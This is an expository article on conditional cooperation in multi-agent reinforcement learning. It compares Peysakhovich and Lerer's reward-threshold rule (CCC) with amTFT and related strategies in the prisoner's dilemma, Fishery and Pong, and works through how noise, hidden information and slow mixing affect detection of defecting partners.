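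If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the error rate in Knight and colleagues' tournament, there is about a 10% chance of at least one slip in the first five rounds. After an early slip, two tit-for-tat players do better than two CCC agents, since they still average 2.5. After a later slip, CCC does better because it needs at most one round of retaliation to restore cooperation. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) examines Contrite Tit For Tat, a strategy designed to handle such slips. It keeps track of the two players' "standings", roughly whether each has behaved well. When both players use it, it copes with accidental defections much better than tit-for-tat, but it is vulnerable to mistakes about what the other player did. A CCC agent can't make that kind of mistake because it never looks at its partner's moves, but for the same reason it can't recognise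 when it started the trouble itself.

More slack would prevent the lock-in. With any α above 1/6, the threshold is below 2.5, and the pair recovers even from a slip in round one. But a partner could then exploit the slack to average more than 3.33. The low percentile in the practical version of the rule wouldn't prevent the lock-in, because two simulated cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma always earn exactly 3 a round, so the 10th percentile equals the average. In games with random rewards, the percentile gives the agents some extra slack in the early rounds.

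### Giving flowers to apologize

Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a partner can speed up the return to cooperation by taking actions that give the CCC agent extra reward. They call this "giving flowers to apologize". In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner apologizes by cooperating while the agent defects, which gives the agent 5 and the partner 0. In Fishery, a neighbour could keep leaving young fish alone while the agent catches everything on its own side.

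The apology has to make up the agent's entire shortfall. Suppose two players have defected against each other for 100 rounds. The agent has earned 100 and would need more than 285. Each round of apology earns it 5 but raises the total it needs by 2.85, so the gap shrinks by 2.15 a round and the partner has to accept 0 for 87 rounds. Compared with continued defection, the partner loses 1 in each of those rounds and then gains 2 in each round of mutual cooperation, so it makes up the loss in another 44 rounds. A patient partner would find the apology worthwhile, but in a game of 200 rounds the partner would end up worse off for apologizing.

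Two CCC agents can't escape this way, since an agent below its own threshold doesn't cooperate. A single exception wouldn't be enough. In the example with a slip in round five, suppose A makes an exception and cooperates in round seven. B then has 22, which is above 19.95, and cooperates in round eight, but A has only 17 and goes back to defecting. After round eight both have 22 but need more than 22.80, so both defect again.

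### Rules that compare both players' payoffs

A player who also knows the partner's payoffs can avoid both lock-in and exploitation in this game. Smale (1980), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Dynamical Systems Associated to Non-Cooperative Games*, studied players who remember only the average payoffs so far. His "good strategy" is to cooperate if three conditions hold: the player's own average is at least the payoff of mutual defection, the partner's average is no more than the payoff of mutual cooperation, and the partner's average exceeds the player's own by less than a small margin ε.

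Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska (2017), in *Dynamical systems associated to the β-core in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, restate what Smale proved about good strategies, for payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. If a player uses a good strategy, the partner's long-run average can't exceed the payoff of mutual cooperation, so the partner has nothing to gain by defecting. Two players who both use good strategies reach mutual cooperation from any starting averages. Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska add that a partner can end up ahead of the player by at most ε. In the game used here, a partner who exploits the slack of a CCC agent ends up ahead by 5α, or 0.25 when α is 0.05.

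The slip in round one is harmless under Smale's rule. A has 5 and B has 0, so B defects in round two while A cooperates. Both then average 2.5, so neither is ahead and they cooperate from round three on. Two CCC agents reach the same totals after round two, but each then defects because its average of 2.5 is below its fixed target of 2.85.

Akin explains geometrically why such rules work. Akin plots the player's own average on the horizontal axis and the partner's on the vertical axis, then draws a line separating the averages at which the player cooperates from those at which it defects. The player can hold the averages at the line if both possible results of cooperating lie on one side of it and both possible results of defecting lie on the other. The player's own move then pulls the averages back toward the line from either side, whatever the partner does. Akin notes that a line with this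 property can't be vertical.

Akin doesn't discuss CCC, but a rule that depends only on the player's own average has such a vertical line, here at 2.85. A cooperating player gets 3 or 0 and a defecting player gets 5 or 1, so in both cases the partner decides whether the next payoff is above or below the line. A partner can therefore keep the player's average just above the line while exploiting the player, and two defectors can stay below it forever.

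In some games, players who know both payoffs can still get locked into defection. Akin considers prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual defection pays better than taking turns at exploiting each other. If both players insist on never earning less than the payoff of mutual defection, his best rules lead either to full cooperation or to full defection, depending on what happened before the players adopted them. Smale's approach also requires information that a player may not have, as Akin acknowledges, and that an agent in Fishery doesn't have.

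### Two thresholds

The assumption that mixing in defection never hurts does not hold in games where cooperation takes several steps, such as walking to one side of a room. In an appendix, Peysakhovich and Lerer replace it with a weaker condition. They require only that, for some number k, an agent that switches policy at most once every k steps earns at least ρ(C, C) against a cooperator.

Peysakhovich and Lerer meet this condition by using the version of the rule with two thresholds. Both thresholds are averages, so the gap between the corresponding totals grows in proportion to the length of the game. With slacks of 0.2 and 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent stops cooperating below an average of 2.40 and starts again above 2.85. In round 1,000 these averages correspond to totals of 2,400 and 2,850, so an agent that has just begun to defect needs at least 210 rounds to start cooperating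 again, even if it earns 5 in each. In round 10,000 it needs about 2,100. Eventually, every stretch is longer than k. Peysakhovich and Lerer explain this in a few lines and don't write out a new proof of the theorem. They think the simple version probably works in practice even where the stricter assumption fails somewhat.

The second threshold doesn't remove the problems described above. A partner can now use up the larger slack and average 3.40. If both players follow the two-threshold rule, a slip from round six on does no harm because the other player doesn't retaliate. But after a slip in round one, they take turns exploiting each other until round nine, and both defect forever from round ten.

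### Long games, destructive partners and known payoffs

Both guarantees apply to averages over infinitely many rounds, and the theorem sets no limit on how long they take to hold. A partner can take advantage of this in a game that ends. Suppose it cooperates for 1,000 rounds and then always defects, against an agent with α = 0.05. The agent has earned 3,000 when the defection starts, and it keeps cooperating until the total it requires rises above that. The partner therefore exploits it 53 times in a row and gains 106 compared with full cooperation. It could exploit tit-for-tat only once. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the time a CCC agent needs to detect exploitation depends on how random the rewards are and how quickly the effects of the starting position wear off.

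Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that there is also no guarantee against a partner who wants to do damage. The proof of the second half relies on the partner caring about its own reward. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma this makes no difference, since a player who defects always gets at least 1. But suppose each player had a third move that made both players lose 10, whatever the other did. Mutual defection would still be a Nash equilibrium, because no selfish player would use the new move. A malicious partner could use it in every round, and neither of the agent's two policies would protect it.

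Finally, the theorem assumes that ρ(C, C) and ρ(C, D) are known, but in a game like Fishery a developer can only estimate them. If the estimate of ρ(C, C) is too high, the first guarantee can fail.

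## Experiments in which the partner cannot be seen

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the rule with estimated payoffs in finite games of Fishery, where the agent never sees its partner. CCC agents did nearly as well against defectors as defectors do against each other, and their partners earned far more by cooperating than by defecting. But two CCC agents earned 11% less together than two agents who always cooperated.

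### What an agent's catch reveals about its neighbour

The lake is a 5 × 10 grid, and each agent has half of it. A young fish matures if it gets to the middle, so when a mature fish reaches an agent, the other agent either left it alone or failed to catch it.

A cooperating agent eats only mature fish, so its whole income depends on what the neighbour does. In the tournament described below, such an agent earned 141 on average with a cooperating neighbour and about 28 with a defecting one. At 3 per fish, that is 47 fish and about 9 fish respectively. If fish arrived independently of one another, a total of 47 would typically vary by about 7 in either direction by chance, so over a full game an agent could hardly mistake one kind of neighbour for the other.

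Smaller or more recent offences are harder to detect. After 100 of the 1,000 steps, the agent would expect between four and five fish from a cooperator and about one from a defector. An unlucky start with a cooperator can therefore look much like a typical start with a defector. A neighbour who took one young fish in ten would reduce the agent's catch by about five fish over the whole game, which is less than the usual effect of luck.

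When the agent itself defects, it also catches the young fish that appear on its own side, and it can't learn anything about the neighbour from their number. Its total is still informative, because two defectors earn only 64 each in a full game. An agent defecting against a defector therefore falls further and further behind what it would have earned by that point under mutual cooperation, and it can catch up only if its neighbour starts letting fish through.

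### The tournament

Peysakhovich and Lerer first ran 22 matchups between CCC agents and partners who always cooperated or always defected. The CCC agents kept cooperating with the cooperators and quickly stopped the defectors from fully exploiting them. For the tournament, Peysakhovich and Lerer drew policies at random from the 50 trained pairs and had them play unfamiliar partners in games of 1,000 steps. They fixed the length so they could compare totals across games.

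They scored the results with three measures that Lerer and Peysakhovich had introduced for amTFT. Let S(X, Y) be the average total of a player who uses policy X against a partner who uses Y, and let C and D again stand for the cooperative and defecting policies. In a symmetric game like Fishery, the measures are:

- SelfMatch(X) = S(X, X), the payoff from playing against a copy of oneself. It indicates how well everyone would do if everyone used X.
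- Safety(X) = S(X, D) − S(D, D), the payoff against a defector relative to mutual defection. The more negative it is, the more a defector can exploit X.
- IncentC(X) = S(C, X) − S(D, X), the amount that a partner of X gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting.

| Policy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 141 | −36 | −31 |
| Always defect | 64 | 0 | −34 |
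| CCC | 125 | −3 | 64 |

Safety and IncentC are differences, but it is easy to recover the payoffs behind them. Against a defector, a pure cooperator earns 64 − 36 = 28 and a CCC agent earns 64 − 3 = 61. A defector who meets a pure cooperator earns 141 + 31 = 172. For the two pure policies, this gives the following payoffs to an agent over a whole game:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
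|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 141 | 28 |
| **Agent defects** | 172 | 64 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the same order as in the one-step game. Steady cooperation also gives the pair a higher total payoff than one-sided exploitation, 282 compared with 200. A defector gains 31 and reduces a cooperating neighbour's payoff by 113, between three and four times as much. This ratio is close to the 3 to 1 ratio between the values of a mature and a young fish.

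The scores also suggest how much a defector earned from a CCC agent. It should have earned at least the 64 it gets from another defector. A cooperator probably earned no more from a CCC agent than the 141 it gets from another cooperator, and by IncentC a defector earned 64 less than the cooperator did, so it probably earned at most 77. A defector earned 172 from a pure cooperator.

Differences of two or three points mean little here. The defector's IncentC of −34 and the cooperator's Safety of −36 should be equal in a symmetric game, because both compare a cooperator's payoff against a defector with the payoff of mutual defection. The CCC agent's Safety of −3 is therefore barely distinguishable from zero.

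IncentC covers only partners who always cooperate or always defect. It leaves out a neighbour who occasionally takes a young fish, although in the prisoner's dilemma that kind of partner profits most from a CCC agent's slack. Lerer and Peysakhovich had tested amTFT more stringently in the game Coins, where the players see each other. They trained a selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent, which left the learner free to discover any way of cheating, and it learned to cooperate. The Fishery tournament included no such learner.

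### What two CCC agents lose

Two CCC agents earned 125 each, 16 less than two pure cooperators. False alarms may explain the gap, because an agent that wrongly treats its neighbour as a defector starts eating young fish, and the neighbour's total then falls too. This is an inference from the averages, and confirming it would require a record of which policy each agent was following at each step.

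If false alarms account for the whole gap, the loss of 16 per player corresponds to both agents defecting about 21% of the time, since mutual defection lowers each player's payoff by 77 over a full game. If only one agent defected at a time, the pair would lose 82 over a full game, and their joint loss of 32 would correspond to 39% of the time. The same average could also arise if one game in five collapsed into mutual defection near the start and the agents cooperated throughout the others. Two CCC agents in the prisoner's dilemma can get stuck in mutual defection like this after an early slip.

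CCC agents seem to have raised fewer alarms with partners who always cooperated. Such a partner earned at least 128, the sum of a defector's minimum earnings of 64 and the IncentC of 64. It therefore lost at most 13 of the 113 it would have lost to constant defection, which suggests that the CCC agent defected less than 12% of the time. That fits the percentile setting of 0.1, under which roughly a tenth of cooperative games fall below the threshold at any given step. A steady cooperator keeps cooperating after a false alarm, whereas a second CCC agent may raise an alarm of its own in response.

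### How the hidden half of the lake disrupted training

Before any of these games took place, methods that predict future reward had failed to produce cooperative policies for Fishery. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect this happened because an agent sees the same empty water after eating a young fish as after letting it go. This is an example of value aliasing, in which situations with different values look identical.

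The effect is easiest to see in an actor-critic method, which trains one network (the actor) to choose actions and another (the critic) to predict future reward from the current observation. Lerer and Peysakhovich had used such a method for Coins. It judges each action by its advantage,

A = r + δV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V is the critic's prediction, and δ is a discount slightly below 1. Training makes actions with a high advantage more likely.

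Suppose an agent is next to a young fish that its neighbour will catch if the agent leaves it alone. Let W be what the pair will earn from all other fish, and ignore discounting. Empty water follows either choice, so the critic can only make the same prediction for both, W + 3p, where p is the proportion of such empty-water moments at which a fish is on its way to the neighbour.

| | Agent eats the fish | Agent lets it go |
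|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Critic's prediction for the rest | W + 3p | W + 3p |
| Total according to the critic | 1 + W + 3p | W + 3p |
| What the pair really earns | 1 + W | 3 + W |

The critic's estimate for eating the fish is 1 higher than for letting it go, whatever p is, although letting it go is better by 2. Prosocial training does give the agent a reward of 3 when the neighbour catches the fish, but by then the agent is doing something else, such as stepping to the left, and the update credits that step.

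Plain policy gradient, the simpler method that worked, makes no prediction. It scores an action by everything the pair earned from that step until the end of the game, compared with the average for a batch of games. The neighbour's 3 therefore counts in favour of letting the fish go. Each score is noisy because it also includes the luck of every fish that appeared later, but this luck averages out over enough games.

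The networks needed no memory, because an agent can cooperate well by looking only at its own half of the lake. Leaving a young fish is always the right choice, whatever the hidden half contains. The hidden half affects only how much the pair can expect to earn.

Aliasing doesn't fully explain the failure. Peysakhovich and Lerer report that training also failed with a neural network baseline. In its usual form, that method subtracts the network's prediction for the current observation from the total the pair went on to earn. It subtracts the same amount whether the agent eats the fish or lets it go, so letting it go should still score 2 higher. Aliasing could make this method noisier, but something else may also have contributed.

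*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) works out a related case exactly. A single agent controls a quantity it can see, while a second quantity it can't see keeps disturbing the first. The best policy that uses only the current observation has a control cost 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's. An actor-critic learner moves away from that policy even if it starts there, and on average its updates settle at a policy whose control cost is a further 35% higher. This happens because the critic attributes the effects of the hidden quantity to the visible one, and the actor's updates rely on those mistaken estimates.

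A longer lookahead corrected the problem. The learner then counted more actual rewards before relying on the critic's prediction. In Fishery, a lookahead longer than the fish's journey would include the neighbour's reward of 3, and plain policy gradient in effect looks ahead to the end of the game. Gözel found that giving the agent a memory of past observations did not help, but does not claim that this is true in general. Memory might well help in Fishery, where an agent that remembered eating the fish would know that none was on its way.

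Another solution is to let the critic see the whole lake during training. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* that, for a single agent with a linear critic, access to the full state removes the errors that aliasing introduces. A Fishery developer could easily provide that access, because the simulator contains both halves of the lake and the agent doesn't need the critic after training.

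The failure affects the threshold as well as the policy. If a developer had not noticed that the "cooperative" agents were eating young fish and had simulated games between them, the totals would have been near 64. A CCC agent with a threshold based on those totals would have accepted a greedy neighbour as a cooperator.

### Hidden actions, hidden states and hidden rewards

An agent can lack information about its partner's actions, about the state of the game, or about the partner's rewards. Variations on the lake show the difference:

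| What is hidden | What the agent would see |
|---|---|
| Only the partner's actions | Every fish on the lake, but not its neighbour's movements |
| Only part of the state | Every step its neighbour takes, but not the fish on the far side |
| Only the partner's rewards | Its neighbour and all the fish, but not what a fish is worth to the neighbour |

During play, Fishery hides the neighbour's actions, states and rewards all at once. CCC's results there show that an agent can manage without any of them, but not how much each one would have helped. Prosocial training uses the neighbour's rewards, so Fishery hides rewards only after training, but it hides actions and states throughout.

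It is also a fairly easy test of hidden states, since what the agent can't see never changes what it should do. If the neighbour sometimes fell asleep, fish that swam across during that time would go to waste. The pair would then do best if the agent ate young fish while its neighbour slept, but the agent could not see when that was. Peysakhovich and Lerer's networks, which have no memory, could at best learn a compromise between the two cases.

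### Populations that change partners

Each Fishery agent has the same neighbour for the whole game, so if that neighbour overfishes and the agent retaliates, the retaliation affects the culprit. When agents keep changing partners, retaliation no longer reliably reaches the culprit, and an agent's own experience may not be enough to guide its choices.

Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, found that direct experience alone could not sustain cooperation, particularly in large societies. In their main simulations, 30 agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. In every round, each agent chose a partner, who could not refuse. Each agent learned whom to choose and how to play, based on the last move it knew each other agent had made.

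When agents knew only the moves that others had made against them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 40% when both the choosing agent and its chosen partner updated their views of whom to pick after each game. Leung and colleagues then had one randomly selected third agent watch each game and remember both moves. Mutual cooperation eventually exceeded 90%. In a population of 50 it reached only about 85%, but adding a second observer raised it above 90%.

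These agents knew more about their partners than a CCC agent does, because they saw every move a partner made against them, but they lacked information about everyone else. Without observers, they tended to return to the same few partners, choosing an average of 1.5 different ones per episode, compared with 4.26 with observers. Leung and colleagues point out that this habit harmed them when a familiar partner changed its behaviour.

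Leung and colleagues did not test CCC, and their agents kept learning throughout, so the result doesn't show that CCC would fail in a population. But a simple calculation gives reason to doubt that it would work there unchanged. Suppose 30 players meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1). Two always defect, and the other 28 follow CCC with a slack of 0.05 and a single running total. As long as the CCC players all cooperate, each averages 3 × 27/29, or about 2.79, which is below the threshold of 2.85. They therefore begin to defect against whomever they meet next, usually another CCC player who has done nothing wrong. This lowers the CCC players' average further, so two defectors could be enough to spread defection through the whole group.

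A CCC player could keep a separate total for each partner, but it would learn about each one slowly because it would meet a given partner only about once in 29 rounds. Gathering ten rounds of evidence about one partner would take about 290 rounds. A constant defector would also collect 5 from each new partner before that partner reacted, whereas in a two-player game it collects 5 only once. The player could also keep separate totals only if it knew whose behaviour produced each reward. Someone fishing a lake with several neighbours couldn't tell from a poor catch which of them had overfished.

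*Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026), a report on work in progress, studied a central learner that sets the rules by which a population of 100 judges its members' reputations. Before each decision, the learner saw a sample of 1 to 1,000 interactions. Larger samples generally led to more cooperation, though not at every step. With a sample of one, the learner could sustain cooperation only from a narrow range of starting populations.

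Even 1,000 observations made no difference when nearly all players either always cooperated or always defected. Such players ignore reputations, so judging them better has little effect on what they do. But in Leung and colleagues' simulations with observers, tit-for-tat players became the largest group, and they used what they had seen to withhold cooperation from defectors.

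## Experiments with visible partners and noisy rewards

In Fishery, an agent's own catch is its only evidence of how its neighbour behaves. In many other games an agent can also watch its partner, but a CCC agent ignores what it sees. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared CCC with amTFT, which relies on the partner's actions, in two versions of the video game Pong. When every lost point carried the same penalty, CCC did at least as well as amTFT. When most lost points carried no penalty and a few carried a large one, partners gained by defecting on CCC but not by defecting on amTFT.

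### How amTFT keeps accounts

An amTFT agent has a cooperative and a defecting policy, like a CCC agent, but it decides between them by keeping an account of what the partner has gained by cheating:

1. Observe the partner's action and compare it with the action that the cooperative policy would have taken in the partner's place.
2. If the two differ, estimate the partner's total payoff after each of them, assuming that both players cooperate from then on. The difference is the partner's gain from deviating.
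3. Add the gain to the partner's running debt.
4. If the debt passes a set limit, follow the defecting policy for long enough to cost the partner as much as it owes. Then return to cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who defects on a cooperating agent gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. One round of mutual defection then gives the partner 1 instead of 3, which cancels the gain. To leave the partner worse off for defecting, a developer has to make the punishment a little longer.

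The estimate in step 2 is much harder in Pong, where an action moves the paddle slightly and any resulting point comes many frames later. To connect the two, the agent can use rollouts, simulating the rest of the game many times from the current screen, half the time with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one. It then compares the partner's average payoffs. If the actual move makes the partner 30 percentage points more likely to score a point worth 1, the debt rises by about 0.3. The agent can therefore start to retaliate while the ball is still moving, whereas a CCC agent reacts only after its own reward has fallen.

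Peysakhovich and Lerer call amTFT "intention-based" because it evaluates an action by the consequences expected when the partner takes it. However, the agent's evaluation uses only the partner's action and its usual consequences, not what the partner meant to do.

Rollouts make amTFT computationally intensive. With 32 rollouts of 100 steps for each of the two actions, for example, one real step would require 6,400 simulated steps. CCC requires 64, or none if the developer has stored the threshold. A trained Q function would replace amTFT's rollouts, but Q functions can be hard to train.

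### Pong and Coins with fixed losses

In the Pong Players' Dilemma, a player who scores gets 1 and the other player loses 2. Each point therefore lowers their combined reward by 1, so the pair does best if neither ever scores. Each player is still tempted to score, because the scorer gains 1.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 18 pairs of agents under each reward scheme. The networks received the screen, reduced to 42 × 42 pixels, and the difference between successive frames, which shows the ball's direction. Actor-critic training, which had failed to produce cooperation in Fishery, worked here, probably because the screen shows everything important. Selfishly trained agents tried hard to win every point, while prosocially trained agents hit the ball straight back and forth.

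The tournament used the same three scores as the Fishery tournament: a player's payoff against a copy of itself, its loss against a defector compared with mutual defection, and its partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting.

| Fixed loss of 2 per point | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

Two CCC agents earned 0 each, the most any pair can earn. Two amTFT agents lost 1.6 each. A player who scores once and concedes once ends up at −1, so this loss corresponds to each agent scoring between one and two points per game. The rules differ by less than 1 on the other two measures, so CCC's advantage there may be due to chance.

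Both rules removed the gain from defecting. The results for the pure policies imply that a defector gained about 12 points per game against a partner who always cooperated, and the cooperator lost about 24. Against a CCC agent, a defector scored 3.3 points less than a cooperator did.

Plain Pong suits CCC because two cooperators hardly ever score. Their totals stay at about 0, so the threshold needs almost no allowance for luck. With the percentile and slack from the Fishery experiment, the threshold at the end of a game would be

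0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−24) = −1.2

Earlier in the game it would be closer to 0. A single lost point takes the agent's total from 0 to −2, so the agent would start to defect after the first one. The agent loses little by waiting for consequences, because they are unmistakable.

The results were similar in Coins, a game in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins that appear at random on an 8 × 8 board. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Cooperating therefore means collecting only coins of one's own colour. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained ten copies of each type of policy, and CCC did about as well as amTFT. They also judge CCC to be as effective as a method by Foerster and colleagues, in which agents learn reciprocity instead of following a hand-written switching rule.

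Coins is somewhat noisier than Pong because the number of coins of an agent's own colour depends on luck, but an agent loses 2 as soon as its partner takes one of its coins. Neither game tests what happens when a partner's defection lowers an agent's rewards only after a delay.

### When most lost points cost nothing

In the risky version of the game, the scorer still gets 1. The other player loses 2/p with probability p, and otherwise loses nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer set p to 0.1, so one lost point in ten costs 20 and the rest are free. The average cost is still 2, and they therefore reused the policies they had trained on plain Pong. In games of 1,000 steps, the scores were:

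| Average loss of 2 per point, but usually 0 | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

A partner now earned 5.7 more by always defecting on a CCC agent than by always cooperating with it, but still earned 2.5 less by defecting on an amTFT agent.

The average cost of a lost point is the same as before, but the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 6:

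√(0.1 × (20 − 2)² + 0.9 × (0 − 2)²) = √36 = 6

Suppose a defector would again score 12 times against an agent that kept cooperating. The chance that none of those points costs the agent anything is 0.9¹², or about 28%. In more than a quarter of games, then, the agent's total never falls and it cooperates to the end. In the other games the first loss of 20 puts it far below its threshold, but that loss may come late. The average number of points that the defector scores before the agent reacts or the game ends is

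1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹¹ ≈ 7.2

This rough calculation fits the tournament fairly well. The defector gains 7.2 from those points but loses some of that once both players defect, so its advantage over a cooperator should be below 7.2, and it was measured at 5.7. The agent loses an average of 14.4 on the same points. A defector in its place would also have lost something during that period, so Safety should be a little better than −14.4, and it was −12.2.

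Changing the percentile or the slack would not help, because the agent's total is 0 both when its partner cooperates and when its partner has scored eight times without reducing that total. Any threshold that classifies the second partner as a defector also misclassifies the first. The difference is obvious on the screen, though, where the second partner has sent the ball past the agent's paddle eight times.

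The problem gets worse as the losses become rarer and larger:

| Chance that a lost point costs anything (p) | Loss when it does | Standard deviation | Average number of points up to the first loss | Chance that 12 points cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 6 | 10 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 40 | 8.7 | 20 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 19.9 | 100 | 89% |

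CCC does better in longer games, because the defector benefits from its free period only once. With p at 0.1, that period lasts for 10 points on average, or roughly 800 steps if the defector scores 12 times per 1,000 steps. Afterwards both players defect, and the defector does worse than a cooperator would. If it falls behind at the plain game's rate of 3.3 per 1,000 steps, it takes another 3,000 steps to lose what it gained. Very roughly, then, a game would have to last 4,000 steps before always defecting against CCC was no better than cooperating.

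### What amTFT pays for its safety

Two amTFT agents lost 3.6 each in the risky game, while two CCC agents lost only 0.2. If every partner is a copy of the agent, CCC is the better choice. Against constant defectors, amTFT does better by 9.1, the difference between the two Safety scores. An agent that meets both kinds of partner does better with amTFT when the share of defectors exceeds

3.4 / (3.4 + 9.1) ≈ 27%

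This treats the share of defectors as fixed. But in this game, defecting against a CCC agent earns more reward than cooperating with it, so partners who learn from experience would tend to become defectors if CCC were common.

Part of amTFT's poor score against itself may be chance. The expected rewards are the same in both versions of Pong, so with perfect estimates amTFT would act identically in both. But its SelfMatch score fell by 2.0 between the two, while its Safety score rose by 2.1. Random losses could easily cause shifts this large, because the total penalty for 12 lost points has a standard deviation of about 21 in a single game. CCC's Safety and IncentC changed much more, by 7.6 and 9.0, and the calculation above accounts for those changes.

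The risky game also makes amTFT's own estimates noisier, and Peysakhovich and Lerer note that amTFT needs large batches of rollouts in this game. In a batch of 32, a single simulated loss of 20 moves the average by 0.6, which is more than half the value of a point. If such a loss occurs in the simulations of the cooperative move, the partner's actual move looks better than it was, and the agent records a debt that the partner doesn't owe. Two amTFT agents may then punish each other even though neither defected, but the published scores don't show how often this happened.

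### How noise and slow mixing delay detection

Noticing a defector from rewards alone is an instance of a general problem in statistics. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for detecting as soon as possible that the source of a stream of data has changed. In one example, the average of the data shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 samples, which is too little to see on a graph. A standard method detected the change 60 samples after the shift in one run, but with half the alarm threshold it would have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

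There is a limit to how fast any method can be. If F is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and F is small, the shortest possible average delay is about

|log F| / D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the data look after the change. For independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, whose average drops by Δ when the partner starts to defect, D is Δ² / (2σ²). The delay is then about

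2σ² × |log F| / Δ²

Doubling the standard deviation of the rewards makes detection take four times as long. Halving the harm the partner does has the same effect, which helps explain why occasional cheating is so hard to catch. The rewards in Risky Pong are not normally distributed, but the delay there also grows with the variance. The variance of the loss per point is 4 × (1/p − 1), and the average number of points up to the first loss is 1/p.

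CCC can be slower than this limit because it counts rewards from the start of the game, so a partner can exploit the surplus from a long period of cooperation. CUSUM, the method in Xie and colleagues' example, avoids this. It keeps a score that rises when a new data point looks more like the changed source and falls when it looks more like the original one. The score never drops below zero, so cooperation long ago doesn't offset defection now. But an agent using CUSUM would need to know how its rewards are distributed under both cooperation and defection, whereas CCC needs only a percentile and an average. The agent would also need a way to return to cooperation, since CUSUM only determines when to raise an alarm.

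The formula assumes that each reward is independent of the previous one. In many games, good and bad conditions persist. Suppose the fishing on a lake stays as it is from one step to the next with probability λ, and otherwise takes on a new value at random. A hundred steps of poor fishing might then reflect only a few separate pieces of bad luck. Jiang, Sun and Fan (2018), in *Bernstein's Inequality for General Markov Chains*, proved a bound on how far an average can stray in such processes. In their bound, persistence multiplies the variance by up to

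(1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

and a process like this lake reaches that maximum in the long run. With λ at 0.9 the factor is 19, so the agent needs 19 times as many steps to get an equally reliable average. With λ at 0.99 it needs 199 times as many. As λ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit. At that point the lake is permanently rich or permanently poor, which is the case that reward ergodicity rules out.

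A game mixes slowly when the effects of earlier events take this long to fade, and the more slowly it mixes, the longer it must run for CCC to work well. An amTFT agent avoids this delay if its estimates are good, because it averages over simulated futures instead of waiting for real ones.

### When the visible action is itself a mistake

If a partner means to cooperate but slips, an amTFT agent adds the gain to the partner's debt as if the partner had cheated on purpose. A higher debt limit makes the agent more tolerant of slips, but also of deliberate cheating.

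One possible remedy is to infer what the partner intended. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, tested this in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player's intended move had a fixed chance of being reversed. Their agent knew that chance, treated the partner's intention as hidden, and learned during the game how the partner tended to respond. They compared it with an otherwise similar agent that assumed every move was intended.

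Even with perfect knowledge of the error rate, forgiveness requires a lot of prior trust. When the agent sees a single defection, it should consider a slip more likely than hostility only if it already put the chance of cooperation above 1 minus the error rate. With 5% errors, that means above 95%. If it had put the chance at 90%, the defection was a slip with probability

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

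so the agent should conclude that the partner probably meant it.

Mahadew and Shock ran games of 5,000 rounds, with 30 runs for each setting. Against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better than the simpler agent until the two converged at 25% noise. Against a copy of itself, it did better than the simpler agent at 5% noise, about equally well at 10%, and worse at 15%, where mutual cooperation had fallen to a quarter of rounds. Each agent's retaliation gave the other more reason to expect hostility, so both came to believe, correctly by then, that their partner intended to defect.

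Inferring intentions was also a slight disadvantage against partners who could be exploited. One such partner, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, repeats its move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Both agents learned to always defect against it, which earned them 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. The agent that inferred intentions earned slightly less because it took longer to learn this.

Mahadew and Shock's self-play result resembles what happens when two CCC agents play the prisoner's dilemma and there is an early slip. In both cases, each player responds to accurate information about its own situation, but the pair still ends up defecting. Mahadew and Shock did not test amTFT, which does not model intentions.

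### Combining the two signals

CCC and amTFT have largely complementary weaknesses. CCC works when the partner is hidden and requires only the average payoffs of cooperation and exploitation, but it needs time and a reward-ergodic game. An amTFT agent can react within a few steps and doesn't need reward ergodicity, but it has to see the partner's actions and estimate the value of every situation they might lead to. Small errors in these estimates matter because the agent adds them up. Learned value functions can be consistently biased, and if one overestimates the partner's gain by 0.01 at each step, the false debt after 1,000 steps is 10, the same as for ten scored points.

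Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents for social dilemmas will have to combine the two kinds of signal, but they don't propose a particular combination. They compare the problem to judging someone who chooses between a die that usually gives a fair split of money and one that usually gives an unfair split. In this comparison, CCC uses only the resulting split, while amTFT uses only the choice of die.

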